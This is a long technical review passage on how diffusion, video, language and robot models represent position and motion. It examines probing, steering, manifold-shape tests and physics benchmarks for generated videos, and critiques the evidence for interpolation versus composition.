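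Persistent homology can also confuse a torus with other shapes. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, point out that a sphere with two circles attached has the same numbers of pieces, loops and cavities as a torus. Their test uses the cup product, an algebraic operation that in effect checks whether the two loops combine to form the surface around the cavity. In simulations with 2,000 points, it recognised a torus in every trial at low noise levels, and it also recognised a torus with a patch cut out. That is useful when data are incomplete, but a positive result therefore doesn't show whether a network has filled in a region missing from its training data.

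Persistent homology can also compare layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) applies it to networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The first layer's representations formed either a torus or a disc, and those in later layers could form a circle, matching the circular order of the possible answers.

### Separate planes for x and y

To distinguish the two kinds of torus, Liang and colleagues first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy. They used the participation ratio,

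(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. If the variance is spread evenly over k components, the ratio is k. It is 4 for the Clifford torus and about 2.4 for the ordinary torus above. If a layer had a separate pattern for each of 32 values of x and each of 32 values of y, it would be 62.

For layer 4, the ratio rose early in training, then fell and settled at about 7 after 200 epochs. By then, the first four components stood out clearly from the rest. The first and third formed one ring, and the second and fourth formed the other, as on a Clifford torus.

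A ratio of 7 does not rule out a lot of other structure. If four equal components held 75% of the variance and the rest were spread evenly over 60 more, the ratio would also be about 7. Plots of the first four components would show two clean rings but leave out a quarter of the variance.

Liang and colleagues then compared the directions of the rings, with tests that Cueva and colleagues had developed for models of working memory:

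1. Hold x at one value and let y run around its circle. The activations trace a ring. Do this for each of 32 values of x, then hold y fixed and vary x in the same way.
2. Run PCA on each ring and keep the first two directions, which define a plane.
3. For pairs of rings, compute the angles between these directions. Also project one ring onto the other's plane and measure the error, ‖h − PPᵀh‖², where h is a point on the first ring and the columns of P are the two directions of the other plane. The error is zero if the ring lies entirely in that plane.

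On a Clifford torus, the rings with x fixed all lie in parallel planes, which are perpendicular to the planes of the rings with y fixed. In the trained network, the planes for fixed x were mostly perpendicular to those for fixed y, as expected. But the planes for different values of x were also nearly perpendicular to each other instead of parallel, and the same was true for y.

Liang and colleagues call this representation hyper-factorized. They conclude that the network separates x from y but also treats the values of each coordinate somewhat like categories, with some overlap between neighbouring values. This would explain why the participation ratio stayed above 4. They ran these tests on the wrapped canvas and expect the network to encode positions similarly on the ordinary one.

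This was a change from the first bump study, in which Liang and colleagues took the matching R-squared curves for x and y as a possible sign of a coupled representation. A thesis from the same project, *Factorization and Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2024), reports two compatible findings: the networks learn the two coordinates at similar rates, and the resulting manifolds are factorized and "semi-continuous".

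The evidence for hyper-factorization is somewhat indirect. Fixing x and varying y traces each ring, so the test compares how the network represents y at two values of x. If a layer only added a pattern for x to a pattern for y, the rings would lie in parallel planes even if every value of x had its own separate pattern. If the planes are at an angle, the pattern for y changes with x, which suggests some mixing of the two coordinates.

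The bump images would give similar results. Bumps in column 8 barely overlap bumps in column 20, and a column and a row share pixels only near where they cross, so the rings in each pair are nearly at right angles. The first four principal components of the wrapped images also form two rings, although the images encode position jointly. The participation ratio does distinguish the images from layer 4, because it is about 80 for images with σ = 1. Layer 4 is therefore much more compact than a copy of the picture, but the angles alone are not good evidence that it is factorized.

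A continuous code can also represent distant values at right angles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes features that rise and fall one after another as a language model's character count grows, with about two active at a time. Features for very different counts don't overlap, but the activations still follow a curve closely. Continuity depends on how the code changes between neighbouring values, so the angles between distant values are weak evidence for or against it.

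### Leaving out a range of values

A more direct test is to request positions whose x or y never appeared in training. Liang and colleagues did this with images of two crossed stripes, where the vertical stripe marks x and the horizontal one marks y. They removed every image with x or y between 13 and 19 from the training set. The removed positions form a cross that covers about 34% of the canvas. Its arms are 6 pixels wide, roughly the width of a stripe.

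The arms separate composition from interpolation. In the vertical arm, x is new but y is familiar, so a network that can compose but not interpolate should put the horizontal stripe in the right place and the vertical stripe in the wrong place. In the horizontal arm, it should put the vertical stripe in the right place and the horizontal stripe in the wrong place. Where the arms meet, both stripes should be wrong. A network that can do neither should be wrong everywhere. High accuracy everywhere would show that the network can interpolate, but would leave open whether it can compose.

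The first of three models was trained only on images of crossed stripes outside the removed region. The second was trained only on images of single stripes, vertical or horizontal, at every position from 0 to 32. The third was trained on both kinds of image.

| Training images | New x, familiar y | Familiar x, new y | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed stripes | y accurate, x inaccurate | x accurate, y inaccurate | Both inaccurate |
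| Single stripes | y fairly accurate, but not x at the same time | Same | Same |
| Both | Both accurate | Both accurate | Both accurate |

"New" and "familiar" refer to the crossed-stripe images, since the models trained on single stripes had seen every value of x and y.

The first row shows the pattern expected from a network that composes but doesn't interpolate. The third row supports this reading because the network's training data included a vertical stripe at x = 16 and a horizontal one at y = 16, so it no longer has to interpolate and only has to combine them.

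The model trained on single stripes usually drew just one of the two. It needed very few examples of crossing stripes to learn to draw both. Liang and colleagues created single stripes by placing the other stripe outside the visible canvas. When they also included images in which the second stripe was partly visible at the edge, the model learned to cross stripes anywhere and did at least as well as the model trained on both kinds of image.

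Crossed stripes, however, are an easy case of composition because the correct image is the sum of its two parts. A network can draw them by adding its outputs for x and y, whereas the same addition made the 2025 decoders of Liang and colleagues draw several bumps. The 2024 experiment that combined single stripes with bumps is more demanding because the network has to draw something only where the stripes would cross. Accuracy in the removed region reached 70%, and it was similar when training included only 20% of the bump images.

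### How wide the gap has to be

Liang and colleagues also varied the width of the missing range of x. Accuracy inside the gap fell gradually as the gap widened, and the UMAP embeddings became increasingly disconnected across widths of 1.0, 3.5 and 8.0 pixels. They attribute the gradual fall to the missing positions' overlap with training positions, which is strong in a narrow gap but much weaker near the middle of a wide one.

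A gradual fall in accuracy doesn't show that the network can interpolate, because a network that always drew the stripe at the nearest training position would also become less accurate as gaps widened. With a one-pixel tolerance, it would be right for every request in a gap of less than 2 pixels, 57% of requests in a gap of 3.5 pixels and 25% in a gap of 8. Finding the stripe by its darkest pixel would change these numbers somewhat, but accuracy would still decline with width. Plotting the recovered position against the requested one would distinguish this network from one that interpolates, because the first would produce two flat steps across a gap and the second a rising line.

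Blending can also look like interpolation. For σ = 1, an equal mixture of two bumps less than about 2.8 pixels apart has a single peak halfway between them, so a network that only averaged the images at the two edges of such a narrow gap would draw a slightly wide bump in the right place. In a 6-pixel gap, the same averaging would produce two faint bumps.

*CoInD* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on simple rendered scenes with views at 26 and 30 degrees. Given a label halfway between the two, the model generated a view at 28 degrees. However, the images at 26 and 30 degrees are so similar that a blend would be hard to distinguish from a true intermediate view. The network's blends of the rotated digit were clearly wrong, but the gap there was 40 degrees. A test of interpolation therefore needs a gap wide enough that a model can't pass by copying the nearest example or blending the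 examples on either side.

### Why a hole in the middle tests composition

The first bump study had seemed to show much better generalisation. Liang and colleagues removed a region in the middle of the canvas containing about 3.5% of the training images in one experiment and about 10% in another. In both cases, the network formed an orderly two-dimensional embedding after enough training. Accuracy inside the removed region was only slightly worse when the region was larger. They left open whether the networks had interpolated, extrapolated or composed.

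A hole of this kind leaves every value of x and y in the training data. Suppose it covers x and y from 13 to 19. The training data then has no bump at (16, 16), but it does have bumps at (16, 5) and (28, 16). The network has learned x = 16 and y = 16 separately and only has to combine them, so a network that could not draw anything at an unseen value of x could still pass. The cross-shaped region avoids this because it removes whole columns and rows.

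Even as a test of composition, a small hole is lenient, because some of the success could come from nearby training bumps. If the smaller hole is square, it is about 6 pixels wide, so its centre is only 3 pixels from the nearest training position. The overlap measure for bumps 3 pixels apart is 0.57, compared with 0.21 at the centre of the larger hole, which is about 10 pixels wide.

In the follow-up, Liang and colleagues varied the size and location of a square hole. For bumps, accuracy fell slowly as a central hole grew but quickly as a corner hole grew. A corner hole has training positions on only two sides, so this suggests that nearby examples help. For crossed stripes, accuracy stayed relatively high for every size and both locations, as expected if the network only has to add two familiar stripes.

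The 2025 study found that single-pass decoders do worse on central holes, and Pokel and Grewe (2026) confirmed this in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*. They trained convolutional decoders on a similar bump task with a square hole. The error was much higher inside the hole than outside, and the ratio grew as they added layers. A decoder built to handle x and y separately was more predictable in the hole but less accurate overall. Their own architecture, which assembles its weights for each input from a library of small components, had low errors in both regions.

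The diffusion models differ from these decoders in architecture and training, so the better results in the first bump study don't necessarily conflict with the later failures. But the better results are not evidence of interpolation.

### The percolation account

Liang and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on percolation theory, of when an ordered manifold forms. Percolation theory studies how local links join into a cluster that spans a whole system. For example, water can seep through porous rock only if enough of the pores connect. In the bump task, two training images are linked if they overlap enough. If there are too few images, they form isolated clusters, and the network cannot learn how the clusters are positioned relative to each other. Once most images belong to one cluster, the network can arrange them all on a single map.

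To test this, they simulated a grid of 1,024 bumps one pixel apart, kept a random fraction and measured the share of bumps in the largest cluster. They then trained diffusion models on growing fractions of the grid for several values of σ. Each larger training set contained all the smaller ones, and every model trained for the same number of batches. The models generally needed fewer images to learn when the bumps were wider, as the theory predicts.

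The match with the experiments is loose, even though Liang and colleagues chose the overlap needed for a link, 0.005, because it fitted them best. With σ = 1, this links bumps as far as 9 pixels apart, so a few percent of the grid would be enough to connect most of it. With σ = 0.1, bumps one pixel apart don't overlap and no cluster can form, but models still learned the task from 80% or 90% of the images. Liang and colleagues suggest that the noise added during training makes these tiny bumps effectively wider. If so, the overlap between clean images is not what matters. Results for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 varied a lot, which they attribute partly to unstable training.

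The label encoding is also a problem because it already gives the network information about which positions are neighbours. Repeating the experiment with an arbitrary code for each position would test the theory better. If a network relies on overlap between images to build the map, the threshold should then be much clearer.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies a similar idea to a transformer trained on an artificial language. Its links connect entities with the properties they can have. When separate clusters of entities and properties merge, the model should start to handle combinations it has never seen. This prediction concerns composition, so it doesn't explain how a network could learn values between those in its training data.

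### Moving along the curve between known values

Researchers studying language models often average the activations for each known value, draw a smooth curve through the averages and treat every point on the curve as meaningful. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this assumption for the circle of weekdays.

One test of continuity is to move the activations around the circle of days of the week in equal steps and measure how much the model's output changes. If the circle is continuous, the output should change steadily. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the activations in an early layer changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. Small changes to the early layer also affected a late layer least at the positions of the seven days.

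*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that distances along such curves match distances between the resulting outputs. Gupta and colleagues also found that the choice of layer made a big difference, with smoother changes when they moved the activations in a late layer, close to the output. Few layers remain after that point to turn an intermediate activation into one day or the other, so a smooth response there is weaker evidence of continuity.

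They also looked for real inputs whose activations fall between those of neighbouring days. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving them the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along it.

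There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so stepwise change is less surprising for days of the week than for position. For colours and temperatures, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly as the activations move between the averages for known values. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that an activation occurs naturally.

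Researchers can also test continuity by fitting probes to part of the range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes probes that recognise particular values of a model's estimate of an average. Each probe also worked for nearby values, but less well as the distance grew. On a bump network, a researcher could test a probe for x = 10 at 11, 12 and beyond. The probe would fail at 11 if each position had a separate pattern. If the patterns overlapped, the rate at which the probe's performance declined would show how far the overlap extends.

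For curved manifolds, the probe's targets have to match the shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to score competing shapes on the same activations. For bump positions, the candidates could include a line and a set of categories all equally far apart. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tested for a map of the night sky by leaving out one object at a time. R-squared reached 0.65 to 0.85 in the better models, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. This is good evidence of order across the sky, but leaving out a whole region would be a stricter test, for the same reason as with the 32 positions.

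A researcher could also run the steering test on the bump networks trained without x = 13 to 19. They would average the layer 4 activations for x = 12 and for x = 20, then move from one average to the other in eight equal steps. If the layer has a continuous code along that path, the bump should move by about one pixel per step. If the bump jumps from 12 to 20, or fades out at one place while appearing at the other, the straight path doesn't represent the positions in between. The straight path could cut across a bend in the manifold, so the researcher should also try a curve fitted through the averages for other positions. As in the other interventions, the later blocks would need a neutral label.

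## The same tests on language, action and video models

Large video models learn from footage that, unlike the bump images, doesn't come with exact labels. To probe a trained model, researchers usually run it on new videos made in a physics simulator, which records each object's position and speed.

### Motion inside video diffusion models

Kneifl and colleagues, who reversed a rolling ball by steering, also probed three video models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight. They added noise to each video, ran a model on it once and recorded the activations. These models split a compressed video into small patches called tokens, each covering a few frames, and every layer outputs a list of activations for each token. The main probe was a ridge regression on the activations averaged over the tokens at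 the ball.

The result for gravity is the most convincing, because no single frame shows how strong gravity is. A network has to compare the ball's position at several times. The compressed video for one moment combines several frames, so it contains a little motion, and a probe on it had an R-squared of 0.07 to 0.12. A probe on the activations for the same moment had an R-squared of 0.41 to 0.81. The networks had combined information from across the video and stored the result in the ball's tokens. Averaging over these tokens, only 1% to 2% of the total, worked better than averaging over all tokens.

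In the collision videos, tokens from before the impact also predicted the ball's speed after it. In Wan, their R-squared for that speed was 80% of the R-squared for tokens from after the impact, compared with 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. Kneifl and colleagues call this anticipation, but the network's input was the whole noisy video, including the part after the collision, so it didn't have to forecast anything.

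As a baseline, Kneifl and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the noisy video and the clean first frame, which the models also receive. When the noise had 10,000 times the power of the video, this baseline was at chance, while probes on Wan and CogVideoX could already predict how the ball rolled. The models' activations depend only on their input and weights, so any information about a particular ball's speed must come from the input. The network can only make that information easier for a linear probe to read. Kneifl and colleagues' conclusion that the models add information beyond their input therefore can't be literally true of a label that comes from the simulator.

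A linear probe can miss much of the information in an input. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate 16 possible routes for a self-driving car, each from different starting noise. With one camera, a route chosen at random from the Alpamayo planner's 16 was on average 3.76 metres from the route driven. Using a linear probe on the starting noise to choose the route gave 3.79 metres, so the noise seemed useless. But a small neural network given the same noise reduced the error to 3.26 metres, not far from the 3.09 metres of a linear probe on the activations after one denoising step.

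The video probes averaged tokens chosen using the ball's position in the simulator, which may also have improved their results. A token's activations can contain traces of its position in the picture, so the average over the chosen tokens could reveal the ball's path even if the network had not detected the ball. The baseline doesn't control for this, because the noisy video has no such position codes. Kneifl and colleagues tested for it by averaging tokens that followed a mirrored path on the opposite side of the picture. These tokens still predicted direction to some extent, which suggests that the choice of tokens leaked information about the path, but the ball's own tokens predicted direction much better.

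Researchers can measure such a leak directly with a control network if they select its tokens in the same way. Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, ran this control on Wan 2.2, using simulated videos of everyday objects that fall, bounce and collide. The untrained network scored above chance, which they attribute to spatial structure in the input and the layout of the tokens. Linear probes did better on the trained network, but the gap narrowed when the probe was a small neural network, because that probe could also extract the position from the untrained activations.

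An object's position and whether it was touching something were readable from the first block of Wan 2.2 onwards. Velocity and orientation were only weakly readable at any depth. This seems to contradict Esmati and colleagues, who predicted a ball's starting velocity from three video diffusion models with an R-squared of 0.88 to 0.99. The labels may explain the difference. Esmati and colleagues predicted one velocity per video, for a ball following a smooth curve in a simple animation. Jain and Wu predicted an object's velocity at a particular moment, in realistic scenes where collisions change it abruptly.

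In a very simple video, position can also stand in for speed. If a ball always starts in the same place and rolls in the same direction at a constant speed, its speed is proportional to its average distance from the start. A probe could then read the speed from a network that represents only positions. Varying the starting point and the length of the video would prevent this.

Simulated quantities can also be correlated, whereas x and y are independent by design in the bump task. In Kneifl and colleagues' collision videos, the size of the total momentum has a correlation of 0.85 with the kinetic energy and 0.71 with the total mass. A momentum probe could therefore reach an R-squared of 0.72 on a network that represented only the energy, and 0.50 on one that represented only the mass.

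Changing the scene tests whether a probe depends on such details. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a soda can, the overhead camera with a side view, or two balls with five. They kept the probe's weights and used ten videos of the new scene to refit only its scale and offset. The median R-squared fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan, from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX, and from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora. Probes on the average of all tokens worked fairly well for the soda can, with a median of 0.77, but failed almost completely for the other three changes.

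Jain and Wu also tested whether Wan 2.2 uses its representation of an object's position. They fitted a probe for position, removed the direction it used from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this. Removing these directions raised the denoising loss far more than removing the same number of random directions, or the same amount of variance along the principal components. Wan therefore depends on these directions when it denoises a video. The experiment doesn't show that changing the activations along them would move the object to a chosen place.

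### Models that don't generate images

Researchers have run similar probes on models that output text, robot movements or predictions of their own future activations. These studies help us understand the internal test, but the models don't generate images in which to check the label.

LeWorldModel turns each video frame into 192 numbers and predicts the numbers for the next frame. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced it in a simple environment where an agent moves between two rooms. Singh fitted probes on 80% of 4,000 held-out frames and tested them on the rest. A ridge probe predicted the agent's position with an R-squared of 0.9977, and a two-layer network reached 0.9994. That gain of 0.0017 halves the typical error, from 1.4% of the arena's width to 0.7% if the agent's positions are evenly spread.

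The position probe was a poor guide to whether the rest of LeWorldModel worked. It scored highly after one pass through the training data, and also in versions that never learned to predict the next frame properly. In one series of tests, planning with the model did worse than random actions while the probe stayed at 0.99. Those planning tests used a 32-pixel version of the environment, which looked almost the same as the real one but was far outside the model's training data.

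The score depends heavily on how it is measured. R-squared ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974 in Singh's training logs, but when Singh tested the same encoders on identical frames with one procedure, their scores differed by only 0.0006.

OpenVLA controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* describes probes that predict how the model's embedding of the scene will change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The probes predict the change rather than the future embedding because one step changes the scene very little, so copying the present embedding would give a high R-squared. The data came from 66,931 steps across 400 episodes. Probes on the activations predicted these changes better than probes on the input embeddings in every comparison.

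The comparison slightly favours the activations, because their score is the best of several probes, including some that also received the embeddings. The label, unusually, is a change in the model's own embedding, so a high R-squared doesn't mean the probe can predict where an object will be in centimetres.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with sentences such as "The cup is above the table." A linear probe on a Llama 3.2 model identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a map because the sentence states the relation, so the probe may only be recovering the input, as in the bump networks.

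The arrangement of the relations is more informative. If the model combines directions the way a map does, the activations for "above" and "left" should add up to those for a position diagonally above and to the left. For four diagonal relations, the angle between the sum and the actual activations averaged 67 degrees in the full layer (cosine 0.40) and 6 degrees after PCA (cosine 0.99). If the parts of the two vectors that PCA dropped were unrelated, about 40% of each vector's squared length would follow the map-like arrangement.

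*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* fits both forward and reverse linear probes for a random walker's position and the elapsed time. The reverse probe is especially useful at the last layer. The network computes its next-move probabilities from that layer through a linear step, so a forward probe for the quantities that determine those probabilities succeeds almost automatically. Recurrent networks in the study predicted the next move as well as transformers did, but they had no separate stage that represented the coordinates as clearly.

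Labels from real video are usually less exact than labels from a simulator. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes probes on VideoMAEv2, which analyses video but doesn't generate it. The labels include the amount of movement between frames, estimated from the same videos. If unpredictable measurement errors made up 20% of a label's variance, even a perfect representation could not reach an R-squared above 0.80. Errors that depend on visible features such as blur or shadows are partly predictable, so a probe could also score well by learning the measuring algorithm's errors.

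The table compares how the main studies set up their linear probes.

| Model | Output | Label | Split | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5, Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | Gravity, read at one moment | Five folds, each video in one fold | Clean compressed video, R² of 0.07–0.12 | R² of 0.41–0.81 |
| Wan 2.2 | Video | Position and velocity | By video | Untrained network, shuffled labels | Position strong, velocity weak |
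| LeWorldModel | Embedding of the next frame | Agent's position | 80% and 20% of 4,000 frames | Two-layer probe, R² of 0.9994 | R² of 0.9977 |
| OpenVLA | Robot actions | Change in the scene's embedding | Training, validation and test sets | Input embeddings, shuffled labels | Above the embeddings in every comparison |
| Random-walk transformers | Next move | Position and time | None, all walks in the fit | Probe in the reverse direction | High after the attention layer |

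### Measuring motion in generated videos

To measure what happens in a generated video, researchers have to follow objects through frames that the model may have blurred or distorted. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) has 40 tasks, including free fall, pendulums, reflections and melting ice. For each task, eight video models generated four videos each from the same starting image and instructions, for a total of 1,280 videos. Gao and colleagues measured the results with CoTracker3, which follows points between frames; SAM 2, which outlines objects; and separate routines for angles, periods and liquid levels.

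A generated video has no known scale in metres, so many of the tests use ratios. For example, a ball thrown at an angle θ from level ground reaches a height H and lands at a distance R. With a launch speed v and gravity g,

H = v² sin²θ/(2g) and R = v² sin(2θ)/g

so H/R = tan θ/4. At 45 degrees, the ratio should be 1/4 whatever the speed, gravity or size of the picture.

Most errors e become scores through the formula

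s = 1/(1 + |e|/a)

where a sets how strict the test is. In a task with two pendulums, the squared ratio of their periods should equal the ratio of their lengths, and a is 0.20. A pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, the squared ratio is 2.25 instead of 4, so e is 0.44 and the score is 0.31. If both pendulums swung at the same speed, ignoring length completely, the score would still be 0.21. A low score on this scale can therefore mean that the video doesn't follow the rule at all.

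To check the measurements, Gao and colleagues made 480 simple animations that obey the rules, and these scored 97.53 out of 100 on average. This rules out large errors in the formulas and measuring code. But objects in generated videos are harder to track because they can change shape, split or disappear.

The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 overall. Every free-fall video passed a check that the objects stayed recognisable and moved continuously, yet the average score was only 26.61. Passing that check adds 12 to 15 points, and the physics score counts for 85% of the total, so the average physics score for free fall must have been about 14 to 17 out of 100. But all eight models scored above 93 at showing water settling at the same level in connected vessels.

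### Consistent motion and correct motion

A video can follow a physical law and still show the wrong motion. A ball dropped from rest falls a distance of gt²/2, so after 0.3 seconds it should have fallen 0.44 metres. With half the normal gravity, it would have fallen 0.22 metres. A test that lets g take any value would find no error in either motion. The ratio test for a thrown ball has the same limitation because gravity cancels out. These tests measure whether the motion is consistent, but checking whether it is correct requires the true value of g or a recording of the real motion.

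In *LaWM*, Xiao and Ghaffari (2026) measured both on real clips of moving objects. Their model, also called LaWM, uses learned mechanics to predict an object's coordinates and doesn't generate images. They also had two video models continue the same clips and used a tracker to follow the object in the generated frames. They then compared each path with the object's real path and with the mathematical law for that type of motion.

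| Model | Departure from the motion law | Error against the real path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTX-Video | 0.017 | 0.602 |
| CogVideoX | 0.020 | 0.584 |
| LaWM | 0.021 | 0.368 |

The video models followed the laws about as closely as LaWM did, but their paths were much further from the real ones. The errors are in units of the typical spread of positions in the training data. The video models did hardly better than assuming that the object stayed where it was, which gave an error of 0.616, though CogVideoX continued only 100 of the clips. A nearly motionless object would also fit most motion laws closely, since its speed and acceleration would be close to zero. Reporting how far the objects moved would show whether this explains the low values in the first column.

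The tracker adds errors of its own. On the real clips, its average error was 19.4 pixels in frames of 448 by 672 pixels, compared with 7.0 pixels for CoTracker3. An error of 19 pixels is about 3% of the frame's width here, but it would be more than half the canvas in the bump task. Using CoTracker3 for the starting coordinates reduced LaWM's error from 0.368 to 0.231.

*RigidBench* also compares generated motion with a reference, a simulation that starts from the same frame. Jain and Wu tracked objects in videos from eight models and estimated their 3D positions. They divided the typical position error by the average distance the objects travelled in the simulation, which gave scores from 1.98 for Seedance 2.0 Fast to 2.84 for Cosmos 2.5.

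These values are suspiciously high. If a falling object stayed at its starting point, the score would be at most about 1. Wan 2.2 scored 5.30 in free fall, which is an error of about 3 metres for a drop of around 0.6 metres. But across all tasks, Wan's average error within the picture was only 20% of the picture's height. Much of the three-dimensional error probably comes from estimating the object's distance from the camera, which relies on a separate depth model. Running the same measurements on the simulated videos, whose true positions are known, would show how much of the error comes from that estimate.

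Even with a perfect tracker, this score would not test physics alone. The first frame and the short description don't specify properties such as how bouncy an object is, so several continuations can be physically possible. The bump task avoids this problem because each label has exactly one correct image.

General measures of image quality can't replace tracking. Across the eight models, those whose frames were more similar to the simulated frames tended to have larger position errors (correlation 0.89). Most of each frame is background, so a model that keeps the background still can score well on similarity even if it puts the moving object in the wrong place.

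### Both tests on the same model

Few studies probe a video model and measure the motion it generates. Jain and Wu did both for Wan 2.2, before and after further training on 5,000 simulated videos. The training reduced the trajectory error from 2.64 to 2.11 and made position easier to read with a linear probe. The two scores improved together, as they did in the bump networks, but the comparison covers only two versions of one model. Jain and Wu also chose the trained version that had the lowest error on the same 100 examples they used to report the improvement.

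Their two tests also use different videos, the same mismatch as in the work of Esmati and colleagues. The activations come from existing simulations, while the trajectory errors come from newly generated videos.

The driving study by Zhang and colleagues avoids this mismatch by recording activations while the planner generated a route and using that route's quality as the label. They also subtracted each traffic scene's average from the activations and labels, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising easy scenes. After the first of ten denoising steps, the probe for Alpamayo correctly predicted which of two routes would be better 65% of the time with one camera and 59% with four. Picking the route with the best predicted quality reduced the average error by 18% and 13%, respectively.

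*DreamTraj* (2026) makes a similar test possible for video. It finds an object in the first frame and uses Wan 2.2's attention features at generation step 16 of 40, before the video is finished, to follow the object through the later frames. A researcher could let the model complete the video, track the object in the pixels and compare the two paths. If the early path led to the requested place but the object ended up elsewhere, the error arose after step 16. If both paths were wrong in the same way, the error was probably already present at step 16.
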